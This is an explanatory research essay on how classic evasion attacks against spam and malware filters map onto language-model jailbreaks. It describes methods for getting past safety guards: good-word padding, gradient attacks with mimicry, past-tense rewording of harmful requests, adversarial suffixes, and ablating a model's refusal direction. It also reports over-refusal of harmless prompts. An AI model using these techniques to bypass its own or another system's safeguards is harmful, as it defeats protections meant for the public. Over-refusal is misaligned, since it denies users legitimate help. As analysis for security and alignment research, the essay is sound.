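# What Two Decades of Evasion Attacks on Classifiers Predict for Language Model Jailbreaks

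## Evasion and jailbreaking as two security problems

A classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to sort inputs into categories. Spam filters and malware detectors are classifiers, and they have always had opponents because people make money by getting past them. An evasion attack changes an input so that an already trained classifier mislabels it. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, dates the first research on such attacks to 2004. That year Dalvi and colleagues, followed soon after by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could fool a simple filter and leave the message readable.

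Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have led to a similar-looking contest. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its safety training should have prevented. In both contests, someone reworks an input until a trained system lets it through. The question is how similar the two are, and whether two decades of results on spam and malware predict what happens with jailbreaks.

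### Classifiers and the people who evade them

The simplest case has two labels, legitimate and malicious. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) describes an input x by a list of numbers called features, such as how often each word occurs in an email. The classifier uses these features to compute a single number, the discriminant function g(x). It flags the input as malicious if g(x) is zero or more and lets it pass otherwise. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label changes, and an input's margin is how far its score is from zero.

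A simple spam filter might count three words. It gives "prize" a weight of 2, "invoice" a weight of 1 and "meeting" a weight of −1.5, adds up the weights of the words it finds, and subtracts 1. (This is a linear classifier, g(x) = w·x + b, with weights w and constant b.) An email containing "prize" and "invoice" scores 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, so the filter flags it. If the spammer adds "meeting" twice and leaves the offer unchanged, the score falls to −1 and the email goes through.

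That email is now a false negative, a malicious input that the classifier passes. The opposite error is a false positive, a legitimate input that the classifier flags. The filter's owner can reduce one error by accepting more of the other, by moving the threshold. Flagging everything that scores −1 or more would catch the doctored email, but it would also flag every email that contains none of the three words, since those emails score exactly −1.

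Most training methods assume that the inputs a classifier receives in use come from the same source as its training examples. An attacker breaks that assumption on purpose, which is why Biggio and colleagues consider ordinary accuracy tests a poor guide to security.

Evasion leaves the classifier unchanged, while poisoning tampers with its training data. Biggio and Roli cite Nelson and colleagues, who showed that a spammer can make a filter block legitimate mail by sending spam full of ordinary words for the filter to learn from. Language models can be poisoned too. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that tampered training data can plant a phrase that later works as a jailbreak. The attacks discussed from here on take place at test time, after training.

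In security research, a threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In Biggio and Roli's scheme, an attacker may want to make the system useless to its users (an availability attack), extract information about the model or its data (a privacy attack), or get something past the system while it keeps working normally for everyone else (an integrity attack). Evasion is an integrity attack. It succeeds as soon as g(x) drops below zero, but Biggio and colleagues point out that the defender can undo a narrow success by shifting the threshold slightly, so their attacker pushes g(x) as low as possible.

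Biggio and Roli divide what an attacker can know into the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. This is a strong assumption, but it gives the defender a worst case to test against. An attacker with limited knowledge typically knows the features and the type of algorithm, and can train a surrogate model on similar data to inspect and attack in place of the real target. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs. Biggio and Roli argue that even this attacker needs some knowledge. For example, adding code that never runs has no effect on a malware detector that works by watching programs run, so the attacker has to know or find out that the detector works this way.

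Capability comes down to the feasible set, all the changes an attacker can make while the input still serves the attacker's purpose. A spammer can alter only so many words before the message stops making sense. The author of a malicious PDF file can add content, but removing it isn't feasible. Researchers usually write the limit as a maximum distance d_max between the original input x and the altered input x′, using a measure of distance that reflects the attacker's effort. The whole threat model then fits in one line, an optimisation problem that Biggio and colleagues solved by following the slope of g downhill:

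minimise g(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max

An attacker who doesn't know g uses the surrogate's estimate of it instead. The true label doesn't have to be specified separately, because the spam is still spam after the change. The attack succeeds when the classifier's label differs from the true label.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

A chat model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the conversation so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process with the longer text. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) writes a whole response y as a draw from π_θ(y | x, s), where x is the user's request, s is the system context (instructions from whoever runs the service) and θ stands for the model's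 weights. Because the draw is random, the model can refuse a request on one try and answer the same request on the next, whereas the three-word filter gives the same email the same label every time.

Refusal comes largely from post-training, the stages that follow a model's first long training on general text. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for identifying which texts a model trained on, defines these stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict, token by token, the responses in a set of prompt-response pairs. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own responses and gets a reward for the good ones.

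To teach refusal, developers include harmful requests in the training data. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, samples three answers from the model for each harmful prompt. When these include both a refusal and an unsafe answer, the refusal becomes the chosen response and the unsafe answer the rejected one. The fine-tuning mix also includes ordinary instructions. Without them, short task requests would appear almost only alongside refusals, and the model could learn to refuse everything.

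Latif and colleagues measured the effect of each training stage on an open model, OLMo 3 7B. Another language model judged its answers to harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench test set. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, cut this to 3.0%, and preference optimisation then raised it to 3.9% in the final Instruct model. On a second test set, AILuminate, the rates at the same three stages were 35.4%, 4.8% and 9.8%. Latif and colleagues warn against comparing such rates across judges, so the fall within each test set matters more than any single number.

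*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes traditional refusal training as a yes-or-no decision about the prompt, where the model complies if the prompt is safe and refuses if it isn't. This resembles g(x) with a threshold, though whether a model computes anything like that is an empirical question. For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to a scheme that scores the response. The reward is r = h·s, where h measures how helpful the response is and s measures how well it follows the safety policy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that clearly violates the policy gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little. When a full answer would violate the policy, the model gets the most reward for giving general guidance or a refusal that offers alternatives, so its behaviour no longer divides neatly into two classes.

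Many providers add a guard classifier, a separate model that screens a language model's inputs or outputs. It works almost the same way as the earlier classifiers, by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard at Anthropic that reads the prompt and then checks the reply in the context of that prompt, in batches of tokens, while the chat model is still writing. The threshold is set to limit false positives, at the score where the guard would refuse 0.1% of a collection of recorded chatbot conversations. A later version refused 0.05% of production traffic. Its first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the chat model's internal activations, which works like the three-word filter but with activations in place of word counts. The probe passes whatever it flags to a stronger classifier.

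*Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper that reviews how Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI screen their traffic, describes other guards with much the same design. In one cascade, a probe passes only about 8% of traffic to a larger model. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes such layering of safeguards as defence-in-depth, a way to limit the damage when one fails. A jailbreak may therefore have to get past both the model's own refusal and a guard.

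### The same threat model for a jailbreak

Some entries carry over easily to jailbreaking. NIST keeps availability, integrity and privacy as attackers' goals for generative AI and adds misuse enablement, which means getting around restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. One difference is that a spammer wants the message to reach somebody else, whereas a jailbreaker is usually the user and wants the answer. The categories of attacker knowledge hardly change. *SoK* (2026), a survey of robustness against jailbreaks, describes white-box attackers, who can use the model's parameters and gradients, and black-box attackers, who see only its replies, adapt their prompts in response, and may use surrogate models.

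The attacker's capabilities take more specifying. The attackers in *SoK* cannot see the training data, fine-tune the model, or write the start of its answer. These limits are choices, and they don't apply to someone who has downloaded an open model. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) gives an early list of what a study should state, including the system prompt, which part of the input the attacker controls, whether images or audio count, how many tokens the attacker may change, and whether the target is one exact string or any unwanted behaviour. The paper recommends keeping the limits loose, because a defence built for a narrow threat model is more likely to break when somebody relaxes those limits.

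Some entries have no clear counterpart. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that research on attacks against machine learning has moved from well-defined problems to poorly defined ones. They list seven difficulties and find six of them in jailbreak research. The exception is the difficulty of defining the boundaries of the training data, because a jailbreak doesn't depend on them.

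The true label is harder to define for jailbreaking than for spam. The person who receives an email can say whether it is spam, but whether a request is harmful can depend on who is asking and why, and the model has only the text. Yuan and colleagues use the term dual-use for requests that seem legitimate but could do harm if answered in enough operational detail, with biology and cybersecurity as the standard cases. They sorted their test prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, but concede that intent is fairly subjective. Schwinn and colleagues say that what counts as harmful varies with culture, upbringing and age. There is also no agreement on which text to label. The label applies to the prompt in refusal training, to the response in OpenAI's newer training, and to the two together in Anthropic's guard.

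The allowed changes are no easier to define. Researchers who attack image classifiers mostly agreed on tiny perturbations, such as changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. They needed a limit because the right answer depends on the picture, so replacing a cat with a dog would not count as an attack. Rando and colleagues point out that jailbreaks have no such limit. A harmful answer is unwelcome whatever input produced it, so the attacker may send anything. Some inputs still ought not to count, such as asking a model to repeat harmful text that the attacker supplied, but researchers have no common rule for excluding them. The contrast is sharpest with images, because spam and malware research never had one natural measure of distance either, and Biggio and colleagues leave the choice to the application. In this respect, jailbreaks may be closer to the older security work than to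 the image research that followed it.

Success is easy to measure for attacks on a classifier, whose mistakes can be counted, but a jailbreak produces free text, and someone has to decide whether it is harmful. Early studies searched the reply for fixed phrases. Most now use another language model as the judge and report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a response that the judge counts as a success. Rando and colleagues see several problems with this. Many judges count anything short of a refusal as a success, even when the content is harmless. An attack may fool the judge as well as the target model. And a defence that filters its outputs with the judge's own model gets a perfect score because it blocks every response the judge would count as a success.

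Even careful teams differ in what they count as harmful. Latif and colleagues score the final answer and the visible reasoning separately, since a model can work out harmful details in its reasoning and then refuse. Cunningham and colleagues count a response as harmful only if it meets at least half as many rubric criteria as an unguarded model's answer.

Rando and colleagues consider the objection that the problem has become easier to define, not harder, because a rule that the model should never produce certain outputs, in any context, is easier to state than correct behaviour on every possible image. They reply that a harmful request can be split into harmless-looking questions, which makes "never" hard to define and test. Another objection is that researchers have only given up toy problems for the real one. That is partly right, since they could still study jailbreaks with, for example,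 a prefix of fixed length. Rando and colleagues recommend more work on such narrow problems when the aim is scientific understanding. Until such work becomes common, anyone who tests the older theory on language models has to choose a definition of harm, a limit on the attacker and a judge, and these choices can change the result.

### Seven predictions

The older literature supports at least seven predictions that researchers can check against language models:

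1. Attackers change the features that cost them least and move the score most.
2. Attacks that push the score far past the decision boundary beat attacks that barely cross it.
3. Attacks built on a surrogate model often work on the real target too, a property called transferability.
4. An evasive input must keep its harmful function, and this limits what the attacker can change.
5. One error rate cannot describe a system's security; that takes a security evaluation curve, which plots error under attack against increasing attack strength.
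6. Robustness to attacks that ignore a defence is little evidence of robustness to adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of that defence.
7. A tighter filter stops more attacks and flags more legitimate inputs.

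## How spam and malware filters were evaded

Before anyone had a theory of evasion, spammers were changing words that were easy to alter and had a large effect on a filter's score. Once filters gave "Viagra" a heavy weight, spammers wrote "vi@gra", which people read just as easily but filters treated as a new word with no history of appearing in spam. Wittel and Wu's *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* classifies the tricks in use by 2004. Some disrupt the step that splits a message into words, for instance by putting spaces inside a word. Some hide the text behind an unusual encoding. Others leave the sales pitch unchanged and add words to outweigh it, chosen either at random or by guessing which ones the filter associates with legitimate mail.

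As filters changed, spammers kept the same offers and changed whatever the current filter measured. Biggio and Roli report that in 2005 spammers began moving the whole message into an attached picture, so that text filters had no suspicious words to count. Image spam surged in 2006 and 2007, and defenders responded with signatures of known spam pictures and with software that reads text in images. Spammers then covered the pictures with random noise, much like the distorted letters (CAPTCHAs) that websites use to block spam programs. The next filters ignored the text and classified the pictures by low-level visual features. Image spam has since declined, and spammers have moved on to other tricks.

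Adding random words was the simplest trick, and the evidence on whether it worked is mixed. Wittel and Wu took one short spam message, added between 10 and 400 words to it, made a thousand versions at each length, and ran them through two filters. CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes labelled none of the 1,000 messages with 100 random dictionary words as legitimate, though it was unsure about 978 of them. When the 100 words came from a list of common English words, it labelled 943 as legitimate. With 400 random dictionary words, it labelled 858 as legitimate. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a 2004 demonstration in which random words instead made filtering more accurate. This is plausible if spammers had been padding their mail for a while, because rare dictionary words would then appear more often in spam than in ordinary email. Wittel and Wu suspected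 that differences in training mail or scoring explained the conflict. Their own results are also limited to a single message.

### Classification as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described evasion as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with its own gains and losses. In the paper's spam experiments, the spammer gains 20 units for each spam that gets through and loses 1 unit for each added word. A rational spammer therefore gives up on any message that would need more than about 20 added words. The filter's owner loses 1 unit when a spam gets through and 10, 100 or 1,000 units when the filter blocks a legitimate email.

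The filter in these experiments is naive Bayes, which was the standard choice for spam. It treats words as independent of one another given the class, so each word contributes a fixed amount to the score:

log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ]

A word's contribution is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the contributions and compares the total with a threshold, which makes it a linear classifier like the three-word filter. The adversary then looks for the least burdensome set of changes that brings the score below the threshold, which Dalvi and colleagues call the minimum-cost camouflage. Finding it exactly is as hard as the knapsack problem, a packing puzzle with no known fast solution in general, but rounding the scores makes it quick to solve approximately. When all words are equally burdensome to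 add, the spammer can start with the word that lowers the score most, continue in that order, and stop as soon as the message passes.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the attack on a naive Bayes filter, using 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. With the lowest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, the filter missed 94 spams without the attack and all 481 after the adversary added words. Limiting the adversary to 200 added letters hardly helped, since 477 spams still got through. When the adversary instead replaced existing words with synonyms, 408 got through.

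Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that accounts for the attack. An ordinary filter estimates how likely a spammer is to write a given message, while theirs estimates how likely a spammer is to send it after making whatever changes it needs to pass the ordinary filter. To do this, it adds the probabilities of all the spams that would be easiest to disguise as exactly that message. An email then looks suspicious if it barely passes the ordinary filter and would have failed without one or two very innocent words. The new filter missed 93 spams when spammers added words, about as many as the ordinary filter missed without an attack, and 164 when they substituted synonyms.

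That recovery depends on generous assumptions. The filter's designer knows the spammer's strategy and the penalty the spammer incurs for each change to a message, while the spammer knows the original filter in full and doesn't suspect that anyone has changed it. The ideal solution would be a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists in a simplified version where each change either carries a fixed penalty or is impossible. They left the question open for the general game, partly because the number of possible strategies is enormous.

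When the game was repeated over many rounds, with the spammer relearning the filter each time, it never settled, and the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. Words that looked innocent in one round appeared in so much spam that they stopped helping the spammer. The spammer then dropped them, and they came to look innocent again.

### Finding the innocent words

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) dropped the assumption that the attacker can read the filter's weights, which a real spammer can't do. It assumed only that the attacker can send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. The attacker needs to find just one message that passes and stays close to the original spam, which doesn't require reconstructing the whole filter. Lowd and Meek studied how many test messages this takes.

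If a filter is linear and its features are continuous, an attacker can estimate every weight from a manageable number of queries. The best attack then changes only the feature that lowers the score most for a given loss of usefulness to the attacker, and changes it as far as necessary. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) describes a similar weakness in a real spam filter. Most filters counted a word once per message however often it appeared, but POPFile counted repetitions, so a spammer could exploit it by repeating one word.

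The problem is harder when each feature only records whether a word is present. Even working out whether a particular word can change the filter's decision is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows an efficient general method. Attackers can manage without this information by using Lowd and Meek's method, which starts with a legitimate email and treats it as a heavily changed version of the spam. It undoes any change that isn't needed to get the message past the filter, and replaces two changes with one wherever the message still passes. When no such step remains, the message has at most twice as many changes as the best possible attack. If an attack with fewer than half as many changes existed, one of its changes would have to do more than the two weakest changes in the current message combined, and the method would have found that swap.

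Lowd and Meek tested this on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had labelled by hand. The median attack changed 23 words against naive Bayes and 10 against a maximum entropy filter, another linear classifier. More than half of the attacks came within 17% of the smallest possible number of changes, and the worst made 50% more changes than necessary, well within the guarantee. When the attacker searched a dictionary of 23,000 words, the attacks needed a median of 261,000 test messages for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maximum entropy. Restricting the search to 1,000 common words cut this to 25,000 and 10,000, but required a few more changes per message. In 16% of the naive Bayes runs and 28% of the maximum entropy runs, the attack could not begin because swapping words in the body of the email never changed the label.

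In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek looked for innocent words that a spammer could paste into any message to help it past a filter. The attacker starts with a spam email and a legitimate one and changes one into the other, a word at a time, until the filter's label flips. This yields a message that the filter only just blocks. The attacker then adds each dictionary word to that message in turn and lists the words that get it through. A version that needs more queries to the filter also ranks the words by how much they help.

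Spammers without access to the filter can guess which words to add. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam. Common English words worked, but a typical spam message needed between 845 and 2,110 of them. Words that are common in news articles, for example, but rare in spam worked much better, and anyone can find them using public text collections. The table shows how many words were needed to get half of the blocked spam past each filter, using the word list that worked best against it.

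| How the attacker chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Public word frequencies | 112 words, no test messages | 149 words, no test messages |
| First innocent words found by testing | 59 words, 3,083 test messages | 20 words, 4,262 test messages |
| Strongest innocent words found by testing | 29 words, 61,982 test messages | 9 words, 68,987 test messages |

Whether it is worthwhile to send 60,000 test messages depends on how much spam the spammer expects to deliver. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 test messages would be reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

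The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same false positive rate, but it was much easier to evade for an attacker who could test it. This was because it gave some individual words so much weight. Adding the word it most strongly associated with legitimate email lowered a typical blocked spam's score by 63% of the amount needed to get the message through, against 13% for the best word in naive Bayes. Retraining the filter to keep its weights smaller forced attackers to add 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes.

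Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. Before retraining, the attacks made naive Bayes block 63% to 87% less spam and maximum entropy more than 99% less. After retraining on mail that included the doctored spam, both filters blocked about as much as they had before any attack. That test reused the same word lists, so it doesn't cover a spammer who searches for new words. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can search.

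### Spreading the weight

Retraining reacts to an attack after it has happened. If a filter is weak because it gives a few words large weights, one can also try to build a filter that avoids such weights.

Suppose two filters flag any message that scores above 0. A message scores 2.5 in both, and adding five innocent words would lower either score by 3.0. In the first filter, one word lowers the score by 1.6, another by 1.2, and the other three by 0.2 combined. Adding the first two words brings the score to 2.5 − 1.6 − 1.2 = −0.3, and the message passes. In the second filter, each word lowers the score by 0.6. Adding four words leaves the score at 0.1, so the spammer needs all five. The words have the same total influence in both filters, but evading the second takes more than twice as many changes.

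If each change switches one feature on or off, k changes can lower a linear score by at most k times the largest weight, so an attacker needs at least g(x) / max|w| changes. That means changing at least two words for the uneven filter (2.5 / 1.6 ≈ 1.6) and five for the even one (2.5 / 0.6 ≈ 4.2). To force the attacker to make more changes, the defender has to reduce the largest weight.

Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, measure how evenly a filter with d features spreads its weights:

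E = (|w₁| + … + |w_d|) / (d · max|w|)

E equals 1 when all the weights have the same size and falls to 1/d when only one feature has a nonzero weight. For the five words above, E is 3.0 / (5 × 1.6) = 0.375 in the first filter and 1 in the second.

Earlier researchers had recommended even weights on intuition. For example, *Multiple classifier systems under attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2010) investigated whether combining many classifiers, trained on random parts of the data or the features, would even out the weights. Demontis and colleagues explained why even weights help and which kind of attacker they protect against. Training a classifier to withstand the worst possible noise in its data is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the weights, and the kind of noise determines the right penalty. If the attacker tries to change as few words as possible, the right penalty is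 on the largest weight, which pushes the weights towards equality. If the attacker prefers to make tiny changes to everything, such as all the pixels of an image, the right penalty is the one a standard support vector machine (SVM) already uses. In tests on spam and PDF malware, where the attacker changed as few features as possible, the classifier with the penalty on its largest weight held up best.

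*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) modifies Drebin, a linear Android malware detector, by putting upper and lower limits on every weight. Drebin checks apps for thousands of features, such as the permissions they request. An attacker who knew the original detector's weights could cut its detection rate to 60% by changing two features per app. With the limits, cutting it to 60% took fifteen changes. The modified detector caught slightly less malware when nobody was attacking, and it had to check many more features, a real drawback on a phone.

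However, *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) trained 200 linear spam filters on different samples of email and found almost no correlation between how even a filter's weights were and how many words an attacker had to change. The paper suggests this is because evenness depends only on the weights, not on the data. A spammer can't insert a word that is already in the message or remove one that isn't there, so a heavy weight on a word matters only if the spammer can usefully add or remove that word.

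The two findings can both be true. The 200 filters came from the same training method and differed only in the emails they saw, while the Android study forced the weights to be much more even than training would have made them. Evenness can therefore be a poor way to rank ordinary filters and still help when a designer imposes it. It is safer to attack each candidate filter and count the changes needed to evade it, as *Adversarial Feature Selection* does for its own defence. Choosing the filter's words by this count as well as by accuracy made evasion consistently harder, but an attacker who knew the chosen words and had only a surrogate filter to practise on could still get almost any spam through by changing up to 20 of them.

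### Following the gradient

The attacks so far rely on each word having a fixed weight. In a nonlinear classifier, a feature's effect depends on the rest of the input, so no single list of innocent words works for every message. To handle this, Biggio and colleagues in 2013 used the gradient of g, which measures how fast the score rises or falls as each feature changes from a given input. The gradient works like a set of local weights, which the attacker recalculates after each change to the input.

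The attack starts from the malicious input and takes a small step in the direction that lowers g fastest. If the step takes the input further than d_max from the original, the attack projects it back to the edge of the allowed region. It then recalculates the gradient and steps again, until g stops falling. The attack continues past the decision boundary because the surrogate only approximates the boundary's location. Where features are whole numbers, such as word counts, the attacker can't follow the gradient exactly, so they make the available change that best lines up with it.

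Two things can go wrong. The score may be flat around the starting point, which leaves the attacker with no direction to follow. Or the path may lead to strange inputs, unlike anything in the training data, legitimate or malicious. The classifier had no examples there to shape its scores, so a low score on a surrogate says little about the real target. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards inputs for resembling legitimate ones:

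minimise g(x′) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x′ − xᵢ)/h) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max

Here x₁ to x_n are legitimate samples that the attacker has collected. The function k shrinks as x′ moves away from a sample, h sets how quickly it shrinks, and λ sets how much weight the attack gives to resembling the legitimate samples. Setting λ = 0 gives the plain attack. Biggio and colleagues call the extra term mimicry, after a technique for disguising hostile network traffic as normal traffic.

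The paper compared the two attacks on handwritten digits, using a classifier that told 3s from 7s. The plain attack quickly turned a 3 into an image that the classifier labelled a 7, though it barely looked like a 7. With mimicry, the classifier's score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a blend of the two digits. Mimicry was unnecessary against this simple classifier, but it proved useful in a more realistic test.

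That test used PDF files, which were then a popular way to spread malware. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, 2019) ranks them as the most dangerous carrier of their kind from 2010 to 2014. A PDF is a collection of linked objects that display text, show images or run code, and keywords such as /OpenAction mark what each object does. A detector can classify a file by counting these keywords. Anyone can add objects to the end of a PDF without rebuilding it, but removing one may break the file, so Biggio and colleagues added a rule that no keyword count could fall.

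One experiment used 500 malicious files from a public malware collection and 500 benign ones from the web, repeatedly split into halves for training and testing. Each training set yielded about 100 different keywords. With every detector set to wrongly flag 0.5% of benign files, the experiment measured how much malware each one missed as the attacker added up to 50 keywords. Some attackers knew the detector completely. Others had only 100 files, used the detector to label them, and trained a surrogate on those labels.

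Adding 5 to 10 keywords got nearly every malicious file past linear detectors, whichever training settings Biggio and colleagues chose. Because a linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, the best move was always to add the same keyword, usually /Linearized, until its count reached 100, the most the detector recognised, and then move to the next best keyword. POPFile had the same weakness. Attackers who had only the surrogate did almost as well.

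The plain attack was less effective against nonlinear detectors. It needed more changes to evade an SVM with a curved decision boundary, and neural networks seemed much harder still to evade, though later attacks overturned that impression. Biggio and colleagues explained that the neural network's score was nearly flat far from the boundary, so for many files the attack couldn't get started.

Mimicry made the attack less effective against linear detectors but more effective, often much more, against the curved SVM and the neural networks. The plain attack already took the shortest route past a linear detector, so moving towards legitimate files wasted additions. Against the other models, mimicry gave the attack a direction to follow where the score gave none. It helped even though the attacker could only add keywords and so could never fully imitate a benign file.

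The keywords that the attack changed most were /Linearized, /OpenAction, /Comment, /Root and /PageLayout. They appear mainly in legitimate PDFs, and an attacker can freely add more of them to raise their counts without changing the malicious code. Biggio and colleagues questioned whether a detector that looks only at a file's structure could ever be secure.

### Cheap features in prompts

The first prediction nearly describes the attacks on spam and PDF malware filters. Attackers change the features that are easiest to change and that move the score most, for example by adding a word common in news stories to an email or another /Linearized keyword to a PDF. The prediction is less certain for language models, because nobody can look up the weight of a word in a prompt. Researchers can instead reword or reformat a request without changing its meaning and see whether the model still refuses.

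Some of that evidence comes from false positives. *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2023) contains 250 harmless prompts, many of which include a dangerous-sounding word, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a computer process. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, refused 38% of the prompts outright with its original system prompt. The paper attributes such refusals to oversensitivity to particular words, the same fault as a heavy weight on "prize". These cases show that surface features can trigger refusal, but not that removing such a feature gets a harmful request answered.

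In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had a separate model reword harmful requests as questions about the past. On OpenAI's GPT-4o, the attack success rate rose from 1% for the direct requests to 88% when the attacker could try 20 rewordings of each. Part of the rise comes from the repeated attempts, because the model's replies vary at random. But changing the tense takes the attacker almost no effort, and it had a large effect on refusal. Fine-tuning a model to refuse requests in the past tense largely stopped the attack, much as retraining a spam filter made a spammer's word list ineffective.

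So the prediction partly holds. Refusal in these models did depend on surface features that were easy to change, and changing one of them could defeat it, but we lack a ranking of those features by influence. Lowd and Meek could list a filter's words in order of strength, and the same list worked on every spam because each word had one weight. The past tense was a human guess that worked, and its success doesn't show whether it was the most influential feature or the tenth. Such a ranking would need something in the model that serves as g(x).

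## Whether refusal works like a classifier's decision

The theory of evasion requires a score g(x) and a decision boundary. Spam filters are designed with both, but chat models have no built-in refusal score. Safety training only makes some responses more likely and others less likely, so researchers have to look for a g(x) for refusal in the model's internal activations or output probabilities.

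To serve as g(x), a number has to control whether the model refuses, not just correlate with refusal. Raising it should make the model refuse a harmless request, and lowering it should make the model answer a harmful one. If the harmful requests in a test set happened to be longer than the harmless ones, length would predict refusal without influencing it.

### One direction in activation space

A language model processes text in layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer takes this list as input and adds its output to it. Researchers treat the list as a point in activation space, which has one dimension per number.

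Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in that space. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model, recorded the activations at the tokens between the end of the request and the start of the reply, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

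This difference-in-means vector points from the typical harmless request towards the typical harmful one. Each layer and token position gives a candidate vector, and Arditi and colleagues kept the one that controlled refusal best on a small validation set. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, r̂·x measures how far an activation x lies along the direction. This dot product is a weighted sum of activations, like the linear probe in Anthropic's guard.

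To find out whether the direction controls refusal, they changed the activations while the model was running. In one experiment they added r to the activations on harmless requests. In the other they removed whatever part of each activation lay along r̂:

x′ = x − (r̂·x) r̂

For example, if r̂ were (1, 0), this would turn the activation (3, 2) into (0, 2).

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found a direction in each model's internal activations that controls refusal. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction removed, they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction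 did little other damage. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 79.9% before. But scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, a test about misconceptions and conspiracy theories, some of them close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

These experiments change the model rather than the input, so they aren't evasion attacks. Arditi and colleagues also ran a smaller test that does connect the refusal direction to evasion. They appended an adversarial suffix, a string that makes a model comply, to harmful requests and measured its effect inside Qwen 1.8B. With the suffix, the activations aligned with the refusal direction about as weakly as they did on harmless requests. With a random string of the same length, the alignment stayed high. This is the effect an evasion attack should have on g(x), though the test covers only one suffix on one small model.

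The direction also explains refusal better in some models than in others. On 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set, removing the direction from Llama 2 7B gave an attack success rate of 79.9% without the model's default system prompt and 22.6% with it. For Llama 2 70B, the rates were 62.9% and 4.4%. The Qwen models had similar rates with and without the system prompt. Something besides this direction seems to support refusal in Llama 2 when the system prompt is present.

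### Several directions and one score

Later researchers found that refusal has more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by gradient descent. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely, and removing it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones. They found whole cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions. A cone consists of all the mixtures

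λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero,

where the vectors b are at right angles to one another. Every mixture in the cone controls refusal.

Two directions at right angles can still interact, since removing one in an early layer can change how much of the other appears later. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also searched for directions that don't affect each other in any layer, and found several. They conclude that multiple distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

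That rules out a single feature, but refusal could still depend on a single score. Suppose a model refuses whenever g(x) = x₁ + x₂ − 3 is zero or more, and a harmful request produces the activation (2, 2). The score is 1, so the model refuses. Setting either number to zero lowers the score to −1, and the model complies. Removing either of two independent directions therefore disables refusal, even though the decision is linear with one threshold.

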